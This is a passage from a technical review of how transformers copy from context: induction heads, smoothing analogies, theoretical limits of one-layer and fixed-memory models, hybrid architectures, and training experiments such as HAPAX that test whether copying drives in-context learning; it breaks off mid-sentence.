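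As an example, suppose $k=2$ and a passage with 200 earlier positions has reached "Dr Bran" for the second time. One position, "quill", follows an exact match. Two others, both "flakes", follow "Bran" without "Dr". The remaining 197 match neither word. With $\beta=3$, the weights are 403 for the exact match, 20 for each partial match and 1 for each of the rest. "Quill" gets 63% of the probability, "flakes" gets 6%, and the other words share 31% according to how often they occur. With $\beta=10$, "quill" gets over 99.9%. If "Dr Bran" had never occurred before, the partial matches would have the largest weights, and "flakes" would get over 99% with $\beta=10$.

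Speech engineers have long blended estimates from longer and shorter contexts in a similar way, using Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. They usually fixed the blend in advance, whereas the transformer's blend depends on how many matches of each kind the text contains. On this account, the small amount of attention that fell on non-matching tokens in the sequence A B C A is useful smoothing rather than a defect, provided its size suits the data.

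### Pseudocounts from a start token

The start token offers another way to avoid zero probabilities. Let $p_m$ be the unknown probability that token $m$ follows A. Before seeing any text, suppose the probabilities follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_m p_m^{\alpha-1}$. A small $\alpha$ expresses the belief that A has only a few likely successors, and a large $\alpha$ the belief that many tokens are about equally likely. The observed successors have a probability proportional to $\prod_m p_m^{n_m}$. Multiplying the two gives

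$$\prod_m p_m^{\,n_m+\alpha-1}$$

which is again a Dirichlet distribution, now with parameters $n_m+\alpha$. The best prediction for the next token is the average of $p_m$ under this distribution:

$$P(m\mid A)=\frac{n_m+\alpha}{n+\alpha V}$$

This is equivalent to adding $\alpha$ imaginary observations, or pseudocounts, of every token. For the example with three Bs, one C and ten possible tokens, the estimates are as follows.

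| Token | Strict count | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75 | 3.5/9 = 0.39 | 3.1/5 = 0.62 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.5/9 = 0.17 | 1.1/5 = 0.22 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0.5/9 = 0.056 | 0.1/5 = 0.02 |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the loss from 0.94 to 0.48 nats if the next token is B, but raises it from 2.9 to 3.9 nats if the next token is one of the eight unseen tokens.

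In the construction, the start token carries an equal share of every token in the vocabulary. The head reproduces the add-alpha formula if it attends only to exact matches and the start token, and gives the start token $\alpha V$ times the attention of one match. At $\alpha=0.5$, the start token gets 5/9 of the attention and each of the four matches gets 1/9. B gets 3/9 from its matches and a tenth of 5/9 from the start token, for the same total of 0.39. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, however, the start token adds almost nothing to the head's output.

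A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so D'Angelo and colleagues also trained small models, with a vocabulary of five tokens and $k=2$. They found the predicted attention patterns even in a standard transformer with an MLP. The trained models performed nearly as well as add-alpha smoothing on data where it was the best possible method. When contexts that shared their most recent token also tended to share successors, the models blended context lengths and outperformed add-alpha smoothing with every fixed $\alpha$ in the comparison. The optimal values of $\beta$ and $\kappa$ remain an open question, and the researchers set the start token's vector to the uniform value by hand. There is less evidence from language. Partial matches could explain some of what Redwood's exact-matching rule missed in an induction head, but so could other things.

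### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit on every possible setting of the weights. In their version of the task, the model must output, for each token, whatever followed the most recent earlier copy of it. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits of precision. A one-layer transformer that solves the task for all texts of $n$ tokens must satisfy

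$$h\,m\,p\ \ge\ c\,n$$

for some constant $c$. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length and a precision that grows with the logarithm of $n$. For a text of a million tokens, and leaving constants aside, this is the difference between about 20 and a million.

The proof turns a one-layer transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits. Bob holds a number between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit at that position. Only Alice may send a message, and she does not know Bob's number. She has to send at least $k$ bits, because with fewer she would send the same message for two different strings, and Bob would get a wrong answer for some position where they differ.

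Alice and Bob now write a text together. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is

$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

The correct output at the final question mark is the token that followed the earlier one, which is Bob's bit, 0.

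In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average that splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{Alice}}w_jv_j+\sum_{\text{Bob}}w_jv_j}{\sum_{\text{Alice}}w_j+\sum_{\text{Bob}}w_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the value at position $j$ and $w_j$ is the exponential of its score. Both know that the query comes from a question mark, so Alice can compute her sums without knowing Bob's tokens. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of her total weight, which takes about $hmp$ bits in total, up to a constant factor. Bob combines these with his own sums to compute the answer. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, Alice's message would be too short for Bob to do this.

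The argument fails with a second layer, because a previous-token head in the first layer writes Bob's tokens into Alice's positions, so she can no longer compute her sums on her own. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head in each of two layers is enough for the basic task, without MLPs. The first layer can use position alone and the second token content alone, as in the circuit that Elhage and colleagues found by reading weights. To match on $k$ preceding tokens, earlier constructions used either more heads as $k$ grew or a third layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for any $k$.

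The lower bound allows any computation after the attention layer, so it holds however large the MLP is. But it only rules out success on very long texts. A layer with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision has an $hmp$ of about 147,000, so the theorem does not rule out success on texts of 1,024 tokens. With enough heads and width, a one-layer model could in principle collect the entire text at the last position and do the matching in its MLP, though training might not find such weights. Sanford and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which two-layer models learned the task and one-layer models had difficulty.

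The theorem also applies only to transformers. Mamba, an alternative architecture, carries information forward in a running state. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) found that a single Mamba layer learns the add-alpha estimate with $\alpha=1$ on Markov chains. They trace this to the layer's convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, so the model doesn't need a separate previous-token head. A first-order chain over a small vocabulary is an easy case for such a model because it only has to store a table of $V^2$ counts.

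### Copying with a fixed memory

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved what happens when a model has to remember more than its state can hold. The result covers any model that reads a text one token at a time, updates a fixed-size state and predicts from that state. This includes Mamba and older recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

Suppose such a model reads a random string of $L$ tokens, then a marker that tells it to repeat the string. Everything it writes afterwards depends on its state at that moment. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values, so the model can produce at most $2^b$ different answers, while there are $V^L$ equally likely strings. Hence

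$$P(\text{perfect copy})\le\frac{2^b}{V^L}=2^{\,b-L\log_2V}$$

A uniformly random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ contains $L\log_2 V$ bits of information. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 15,600 bits, or 15.6 per token. A model whose state is 20 bits too small to hold the string can copy at most about one such string in a million correctly, no matter how many weights it has or how long it is trained.

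Transformers avoid this limit because they store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that looks up the last $n$ tokens in the original string and copies the token that followed them. The lookup fails only if the same $n$ tokens occur twice. In a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/V^n$. For 1,000 random letters from an alphabet of 26, this bound is 8% for $n=5$ and 0.3% for $n=6$.

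In practice, the memory bound rarely limits the copying of short passages. The researchers estimate that a state of a thousand 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Ordinary language also takes less memory than random tokens. At a loss of 2.7 nats per token, an ideal code would store 1,000 tokens in about 3,900 bits. The theorem does not establish whether a model with enough memory will learn to use it.

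In experiments now more than two years old, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba and LSTM models failed on strings only slightly longer, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding copied strings of 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. That transformer seemed to use the method constructed in the proof, since its accuracy dropped when the string contained a repeated run of five or more tokens but not when the run was shorter.

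Among models already trained on ordinary text, a transformer with 410 million weights was better at finding a person's number in a telephone list than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion once the list reached about 70 entries. In a related copying test, the largest Mamba models had room in their state for the passages but still did worse than the smallest transformer, so the theorem alone cannot explain the gap. Another experiment isolated the role of memory by giving the model the search key before the text instead of after it. The model could then ignore everything that did not match, and the fixed-state models handled longer strings perfectly.

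### Which layers do the copying in hybrid models

Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining the two designs, and many recent open models do. Qwen3.5, for example, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports tests that disable one type of layer. As one would expect, removing attention does more damage to answering questions from a text, and removing the recurrent layers does more to general language modelling.

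Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two memories more precisely. They let Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a passage, erased either the KV cache or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. With only the KV cache, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a value or a list item. With only the recurrent state, their accuracy was zero. The pattern reversed when the models had to follow an instruction to answer in a particular language. They kept 70–80% of their normal performance with only the recurrent state, and about 1% with only the KV cache.

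Erasing one memory puts a model in a condition that never occurs in training, which could explain some of the collapse. Afendulev and colleagues addressed this by pairing the KV cache from one passage with the recurrent state from another, so that both memories came from normal text. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value stored in the first passage, in the language requested by the second.

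Lookup through the recurrent state also failed on very short dictionaries that would easily have fitted, so the memory bound does not explain the zero score. Recurrent models without attention can do at least some lookup of this kind. A plausible explanation is that training does little to make the recurrent layers store exact items when attention can already retrieve them. The state does keep some information about the items. After reading "bed", "pillow" and "tired", models with only the recurrent state often wrongly reported that the related word "sleep" had been on the list.

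Recurrent layers also play a part in copying. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for one value. Removing the earliest recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less, even with every attention layer intact. In Qwen3.5-9B, the decisive lookup happens in one attention layer, and the three recurrent layers just before it prepare the query. When Zeng and colleagues copied the output of those three layers at the final position from one prompt into another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 97–99% of cases.

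The two findings are compatible. Afendulev and colleagues erased what the recurrent layers had stored from the passage, but those layers still processed the question, which is where the query comes from. *The Key Handoff* (2026) describes four hybrids in which recurrent layers carry the search key to an attention layer. However, changing a fact in the recurrent memory after the last attention layer also shifted the answer, so attention does not do all the retrieval.

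### A component built for copying

A transformer can represent copying with two layers, but *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that much larger transformers learn it imperfectly. Godey and Artzi added a small copying component next to the usual output layer. It compares a query from the current position with a key from every position in the text, and adds up the attention on each token to get a probability of copying it. The final prediction mixes these probabilities with those from the output layer, as in the early cache models, except that the model learns to set the mixing weight separately for each token. A learned "sink" lets the model avoid copying when no earlier token fits. Training the parts together is essential. When Godey and Artzi added the cache of Grave and colleagues to their already trained transformers, the best cache weight was 0.002 or less and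 perplexity hardly changed.

The copying test used a string of random tokens repeated once, and models with 1.7 billion weights. The full-attention model with the copying component predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length. The ordinary transformer, which had 24 layers, got worse as the string grew. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, half its training context, its loss was 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats from uniform guessing.

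The models with the new component copied better but had fewer induction heads. On strings of 128 tokens, they had 4 heads that passed the threshold for induction, compared with 13–15 in the ordinary models. The component takes over the final step of the circuit, selecting the token to copy. It still depends on the rest of the network to record what came before each position, because its keys come from the residual stream. A low count of induction heads therefore does not mean a model copies little, at least when another component can do the same job.

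Godey and Artzi attribute the improvement mainly to training. Corrections from the loss reach the network through the output layer, which compresses a signal over about 49,000 tokens into a much shorter vector. In their 135-million-weight models, this compression removed more than 99% of the signal's magnitude. The copying component loses less because it works over positions instead of the vocabulary. The same problem appears in a task that any transformer could represent, where each text repeats a single symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000, an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy, while a model with the copying component solved the task.

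Two further experiments support this explanation. When Godey and Artzi blocked training corrections from flowing through the copying component into the network, only about a quarter of the improvement remained, 0.008 nats out of 0.031. When they trained on single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257 and no such compression, the component brought no improvement. Both experiments used 135-million-weight models, with one training run per condition. The component also lowered perplexity in small recurrent and hybrid models, but Godey and Artzi did not train any model larger than 1.7 billion weights.

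## Whether copying and in-context learning arrive together in training

Two layers are enough for a transformer to copy from its prompt, but this doesn't tell us when in training a model acquires the copying circuit, or what else it acquires at the same time. Olsson and colleagues claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Their evidence is largely that the two appear together, abruptly, early in training.

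### The phase change

The evidence comes from 34 language models. Some were small, with one to six layers, and about half a dozen were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion weights. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of each model during training and measured the token-loss difference (loss at the 50th token minus loss at the 500th) and the attention heads' prefix-matching scores for each snapshot.

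In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats at first, then rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. For the large models, this window came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. The difference then stayed near 0.4 until the end and was about the same in models of very different sizes. Both facts are surprising, since most abilities improve gradually with more training and more weights.

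Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss, which normally falls more and more slowly, also briefly fell faster again, producing a bump in the curve that appears nowhere else in training. The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so only a widespread change in the model's predictions could be visible in it. Learning arithmetic, for example, would hardly affect the curve.

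One-layer models showed none of this. They formed no induction heads, their loss curve had no bump, and their token-loss difference stayed small.

The choice of positions 50 and 500 doesn't explain the jump. Before the window, loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, but after the window it kept improving well beyond that point. Olsson and colleagues also checked that no scheduled change in the training settings fell in the window, and they saw the same pattern in small models trained only on books. Apart from that experiment, however, the models saw the same text in the same order, with one training run each, so the results from the 34 models aren't fully independent.

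### The Dursleys and Mrs Potter

Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window to see which predictions had changed. Most of the changes involved repeated text. For example, "The Dursleys" occurs several times in the paragraph, and the last of its four tokens, "leys", became much easier to predict.

The first "Mrs Potter" became harder for the model to predict after the phase change. Both earlier uses of "Mrs" in the paragraph are followed by "Dursley", so the model wrongly predicts "D" again.

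The second result is more informative because a general improvement in language modelling would tend to lower the loss on both tokens, while a copying rule should produce errors exactly where a repeated word is followed by a different word than before. The evidence comes from only one paragraph, and the researchers describe it as anecdotal.

### Making copying easier with smeared keys

Timing alone cannot establish a cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at each position with the key of the position before:

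$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$ in training, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token, which has no predecessor, keeps its original key.

Suppose the model has reached the second "Bran" in the passage about Dr Branquill, and the query there scores 10 against the original key of "Bran" and 0 against every other key. If $\sigma(\alpha)=0.2$, the new key at "quill" is one fifth "quill" and four fifths "Bran", so it scores 8, while the new key at the first "Bran" scores 2. The head therefore gives "quill" $e^6$, or about 400, times as much attention as the first "Bran". The values have not changed, so the head copies "quill". This takes one layer, whereas it normally takes a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in another.

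With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the jump in the token-loss difference too, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual, as expected if induction heads cause the jump. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the jump might have come earlier while the rest happened at the usual point in training.

This is stronger evidence than the original timing because the researchers changed one feature of the model, trained ordinary models in the same way for comparison, and found that both the heads and the benefit from context shifted. It also counts against the explanation that the phase change is the point at which a model learns to combine layers, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms alike. A one-layer model still showed the jump, even though it has no second attention layer to combine with.

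However, smeared keys could help with more than copying. They let every head respond to pairs of tokens, which a head could also use to recognise set phrases from stored statistics. The modification also made less difference in larger models. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They interpret induction heads as the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, and suggest that bigger models may have others.

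### Reasons for caution about large models

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had only about 15 snapshots for the large models, so two changes could appear simultaneous when one preceded the other. They also acknowledged that a shared cause remains possible at that scale. Larger models have many more heads, and other combinations of heads may form in the same window and together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do.

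Another problem is that the token-loss difference is relative. Predictions at token 50 keep improving throughout training, and maintaining a gap of 0.4 nats over a better baseline may require mechanisms that form later. The case for induction heads is therefore stronger during the phase change than in the finished model. More than 75% of the final difference appears during the window (which implies a starting value below 0.1 nats), but induction heads may contribute a different share at the end of training. Disabling heads in trained models tests their contribution more directly, and in the small attention-only models it removed almost all of the benefit of context.

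### Training without a reward for copying

The broader claim implies that a model with little reason to copy should have trouble learning tasks from examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Kerem Şahin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tests this by changing the training loss. Its method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

Under HAPAX the model still reads the full text. The loss, however, leaves out every position whose token completes a pair that has already occurred:

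$$\mathcal M=\{\,j:\ (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\},\qquad \mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal U}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

$\mathcal M$ is the set of omitted positions and $\mathcal U$ is the set of all the others. When "quill" follows "Bran" for the second time, the loss excludes the prediction of "quill". In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the loss excludes the later occurrences of "leys" but includes the first "Potter" after "Mrs".

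Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion weights each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX. HAPAX excludes from the loss the tokens that complete an earlier pair, which made up 31.7% of this training text. To test copying, they gave the models strings of 25 random tokens, repeated once, and had them predict the last token of the second copy. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

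Removing almost a third of the training signal might damage any ability, so the researchers also trained a model with the same number of positions omitted at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on random strings was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the randomly masked one and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The number of omitted tokens therefore doesn't explain the loss of copying. The control run ended at 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, so it covers the period when copying normally appears but not the later development of few-shot abilities.

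On held-out text, the losses at the same step were 2.67, 2.70 and 3.76 nats. If the whole gap of 1.09 nats between the ordinary and HAPAX models lies in the omitted third of positions, it averages about 3.4 nats per omitted position. This large penalty probably reflects more than a lack of practice at copying. Suppose "Bran" has occurred once, followed by "quill". After the next "Bran", the loss excludes the prediction if "quill" follows again but includes it if another token, such as "don", follows. "Quill" is therefore wrong whenever the prediction counts, and the model does best to lower its logit. HAPAX thus removes the reward for copying and also rewards the model for avoiding it.

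Measurements of the attention heads fit this interpretation. Of the ordinary model's 128 heads, 12 had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. The HAPAX model also became worse at repeating natural text as training went on.

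Some prefix matching remained even when training didn't reward it. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the parts of a word, and later heads can respond to the information these heads write. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although the later layers still had random weights.

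More direct ways of suppressing the circuit failed. When the researchers penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. When they reset every head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3 in a model with 160 million weights, it ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Models seem to learn to copy despite such interventions, as long as the loss rewards copying.

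### Few-shot tasks after HAPAX

Few-shot ability fell much less than copying did. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. On average, the HAPAX model answered 19.5% correctly and the ordinary model 20.6%.

Some of these tasks are not fully abstractive in practice. In one, the model has to name the instrument a musician plays. There are only four possible answers, so the right one often appears among the five examples, where the model can copy it. The ordinary model scored 23.9% on this task, about what random guessing would give. When the researchers used only examples with other answers, it scored 0.0%. They repeated all 34 tasks this way, and HAPAX scored 22.1% while the ordinary model scored 15.1%.

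| Model | Correct answer may appear in the examples | Correct answer kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 billion weights | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| HAPAX, 1 billion weights | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| HAPAX with similar tokens also omitted, 1 billion weights | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| Ordinary, 2.8 billion weights | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| HAPAX, 2.8 billion weights | 25.2% | 30.3% |

The second column probably makes HAPAX look better than it is. Because the right answer is kept out, every answer in the examples is wrong for the test question, which favours a model that has learned to avoid repetition. The effect is clearest when the task is to label a text positive or negative, since all five examples carry the wrong label. The larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% on sentiment in the ordinary setting and 86.7% in this one. A model using the examples to work out the task should not improve this much when they all show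 the wrong label.

Tasks whose answers rarely recur give a fairer comparison. The 1-billion-weight HAPAX model formed the past tense correctly in 78.2% of cases, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and named the right capital city in 42.3%, against 29.6%. The ordinary model may still score lower on these tasks because it wrongly repeats earlier answers. The results are good evidence that abstractive ability can develop when copying is much reduced, but weaker evidence that HAPAX improves that ability.

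As one would expect, extractive tasks suffered badly. Accuracy at choosing the first of three listed items dropped from 94.9% to 19.1%.

The absolute scores are low, with an average of about 20% on abstractive questions, and 0.4% and 2.3% on translation from Japanese. Mechanisms that only larger models develop would not show up in such a test. The main result also comes from a single random seed, but two further runs with different seeds, hardware and numerical precision showed the same pattern, as did the pair of models with 2.8 billion weights.

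HAPAX also weakened exact copying but did not eliminate it. If the ordinary model stayed near 94% on random strings, a 66% reduction leaves the HAPAX model at roughly 30%, so induction heads could still have contributed. More importantly, Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models go beyond exact copying to make looser matches, such as those between words with similar meanings, and that this accounts for the heads' wider usefulness.

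The stricter version of HAPAX comes closer to testing that idea. It also omits a position from the loss if both tokens of the pair resemble those of an earlier pair, which removed 52.5% of tokens. Copying fell by 89%, and abstractive accuracy fell to 10.9%. This could mean that loose matching matters for abstractive tasks, or that the model lost too much of its other training signal. There was no random-masking control at this level to separate the two explanations. The translation result points away from loose matching, since a model might translate by matching a word with its counterpart in another language, yet translation improved from 4.3% in the ordinary model to 7.9%.

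### When each ability appears

The two extra training runs also show when each ability developed. In the ordinary models, the token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, then settled at 0.42. At the main run's rate of about 2.1 million tokens per step, step 1,600 comes after about 3.4 billion tokens. The peak's timing and height closely match what Olsson and colleagues reported for different models trained on different data.

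In ordinary training, abstractive few-shot accuracy, measured with the correct answer kept out of the examples, rose later than copying. It stayed below 3% until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens, and then rose in the ordinary and HAPAX models together. The HAPAX models improved on this schedule without the earlier abrupt rise in copying, which suggests that abstractive ability does not depend on that rise.

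In the extra runs, the HAPAX models' token-loss difference stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative. By this measure, the models got worse at using context while their few-shot accuracy was rising. The two measures moved in opposite directions because repeated pairs become more common later in a text. Suppose that 10% of tokens at position 50 and 40% at position 500 complete an earlier pair, and that copying lowers the loss by 1.3 nats on each of them. Copying then adds 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 nats to the token-loss difference, close to the value that ordinary models reach, without improving any other prediction.

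Şahin and colleagues checked this by computing the difference only from tokens that exact copying could not predict. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and its score did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's.

### Extra practice at copying

If copying drives in-context learning, extra training on copying might improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Early in training, they inserted short snippets between the natural passages. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens, a separator, and the same 20 tokens repeated. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed the two kinds of snippet. They started with an average of one snippet for every two natural passages and steadily reduced the rate to zero by the end.

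All models of a given size received the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text. Sabry and Belz averaged their results over three seeds. The results below are for the models with 1 billion weights.

| Training text | 19 simple few-shot tasks | 14 standard benchmarks | Perplexity on natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 20.0% | 24.2% | 14.1 |
| With forward copies | 15.2% | 23.9% | 14.9 |
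| With backward copies | 14.7% | 23.6% | 14.9 |
| With both | 14.9% | 24.3% | 14.9 |

Extra practice at copying made no clear difference on the benchmarks and lowered accuracy on the 19 simple tasks, even though ten of them are extractive, the kind it should have helped most. Accuracy at choosing the first of three items, for example, was 69.4% with natural text alone and 52.4% with forward copies. At the two smaller model sizes, the overall differences were small and inconsistent.

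The snippets did not always strengthen the circuit either. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the smaller models, where strong induction heads appeared two or three layers closer to the input. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on natural text had stronger early peaks than the forward-copy model, and it had 12 heads with positive induction scores, compared with 6. The forward-copy model's worse few-shot results at that size therefore did not accompany a larger number of induction heads.

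They also disabled the top-scoring induction head in each layer. In the models with 1 billion weights, this lowered accuracy on the simple tasks by 19.5% of its original value for the natural-text model and 14.5% for the forward-copy model. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%. The natural-text model relied more on its induction heads, but even without them it would score about 16.1%, slightly above the intact forward-copy model.

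Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the loss of natural text may explain part of this result. Random snippets also poorly imitate the repetition in real documents, where a name or phrase returns in a meaningful context. Because they measured induction heads only at the end of training, their study cannot show whether the snippets made copying appear sooner. It does show that training on copying is not enough to improve few-shot performance, even where it produces more induction heads.

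### How much of the original claim survives

The claim about the phase change has held up well. The jump in the token-loss difference moves when copying becomes easier and disappears when the loss no longer rewards copying, which is much stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. Induction heads may account for most in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues defined it, because most of the benefit measured by the token-loss difference comes from repeated text.

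The claim does not extend to abstractive few-shot tasks, at least in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The HAPAX models learned these tasks at the usual point in training, even though exact copying was weak and the phase change was absent. They also formed function-vector heads, which encode the task the examples demonstrate, and their abstractive performance depended on these heads.

HAPAX cannot show that ordinary models solve these tasks without induction heads, because a model that cannot rely on one mechanism may develop another. It also does not rule out the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues suggested for large models.

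## When small models use context and when they memorise

HAPAX removed the reward for copying by changing which predictions counted in the loss. Researchers can also change that reward through the data. Memorising patterns helps a model when they recur across many training passages, but only the context helps when every passage introduces new ones. Natural text contains both kinds of pattern, so researchers train small transformers on artificial data to control whether the answer can come from context, memory or both.

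### Test sequences that separate context from memory

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, used one of the simplest tasks of this kind. Before training, they drew $K$ random vectors (items) and randomly labelled each one +1 or −1. Each training sequence contains 100 of these labelled items, followed by one of the 100 again without its label. The model has to predict the missing label. It can either copy the label from the item's earlier appearance in the sequence or recall it from previous training sequences.

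Accuracy on the training data does not show whether a model uses context or memorises, so Nguyen and Reddy used two kinds of test sequence. In the first, all the items are new, so the model can find the answer only in the context. In the second, the last item comes from the training set but has no copy in the sequence, so the model can answer only from memory. A model that relies entirely on context should score 100% on new items and about 50%, or chance, on known items without a copy. A model that has only memorised should show the reverse.

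A one-layer transformer trained on far fewer than 10,000 items memorised the labels and failed on new items, but when trained on far more, it used the context and memorised very little. One layer is enough here because each item shares a position with its label, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head to connect them.

### Burstiness, global pairs and fading context use

In an early study, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found that models learned to use context when the data were bursty, with items appearing in clusters instead of evenly over time, and when the data contained many rare classes. The effect was stronger when an item's meaning changed from one sequence to another. Natural language has all three properties. For example, the surname "Branquill" might occur twenty times in one article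 and nowhere else, and "the captain" refers to different people in different stories.

In the first experiments, models did not use context and memory at the same time. The recurrent models tested did not learn to use context from such data, though the later result on Mamba and Markov chains shows that this is not true of every recurrent design.

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on text that combined global character pairs with pairs specific to each sequence. The text follows the frequencies of character pairs in Shakespeare, except after a few "trigger" characters. Each trigger has the same successor throughout a sequence, but the successor changes between sequences. After a trigger's first occurrence, a two-layer transformer predicted its successor with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same throughout training and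 95% if they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. The two-layer models learned the global pairs first and formed an induction head later.

With fixed triggers, the induction head was active only after those characters, so even a head that copies from the context can rely on stored information about when to copy. With varying triggers, the head was active after every repeated character, and the model had to either copy or follow the global statistics. It often copied when the global statistics made the copied character unlikely.

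In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that context use often emerged during training and then disappeared, although researchers had mostly assumed it would persist. They trained models on data where context and memory could each give correct predictions, and saw this pattern across a range of model sizes and datasets. The training loss kept falling throughout, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the change. The finding matters for developers who train small models for a long time to make them cheap to run, because the extra training could in principle reduce a model's ability to use new information.

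### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of what happens inside a model during this contest. The data come from first-order Markov chains with ten states. Each chain has a ten-by-ten table that gives the probability of each next state after each current one. The researchers drew $K$ tables at random before training and kept them fixed. Every training sequence is a new sample of up to 256 states from one of the $K$ chains. To test generalisation, they used sequences from chains the model had never seen.

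A two-layer transformer with an MLP in each layer develops one of four strategies, depending on $K$ and the length of training.

| Strategy | Information taken from the sequence | Basis of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| State counting | How often each state occurs | Those frequencies |
| Pair counting | How often each state has followed the current one | Those frequencies |
| Identification by states | How often each state occurs | Stored tables of the chains that fit |
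| Identification by pairs | How often each transition occurs | Stored tables of the chains that fit |

The two counting strategies also work on new chains, although state counting is less accurate because it ignores the current state. The two identification strategies memorise chains and use the context only to work out which stored chain produced it. "Memorising" here refers to the chains, since the sequences are always new.

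A toy version with two states, A and B, shows how the predictions differ. Suppose the training data come from two chains, a sticky chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and a switching chain that stays with probability 0.1. The sequence so far is A A A B B, and the model has to give the probability that the next state is B.

With one pseudocount for each state, state counting gives B a probability of (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.43. Pair counting uses only what has followed B, which is a single B, and gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.67.

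Identification by pairs first calculates how probable each stored chain is, given the sequence $s_1,\dots,s_n$. It then averages the predictions of the chains:

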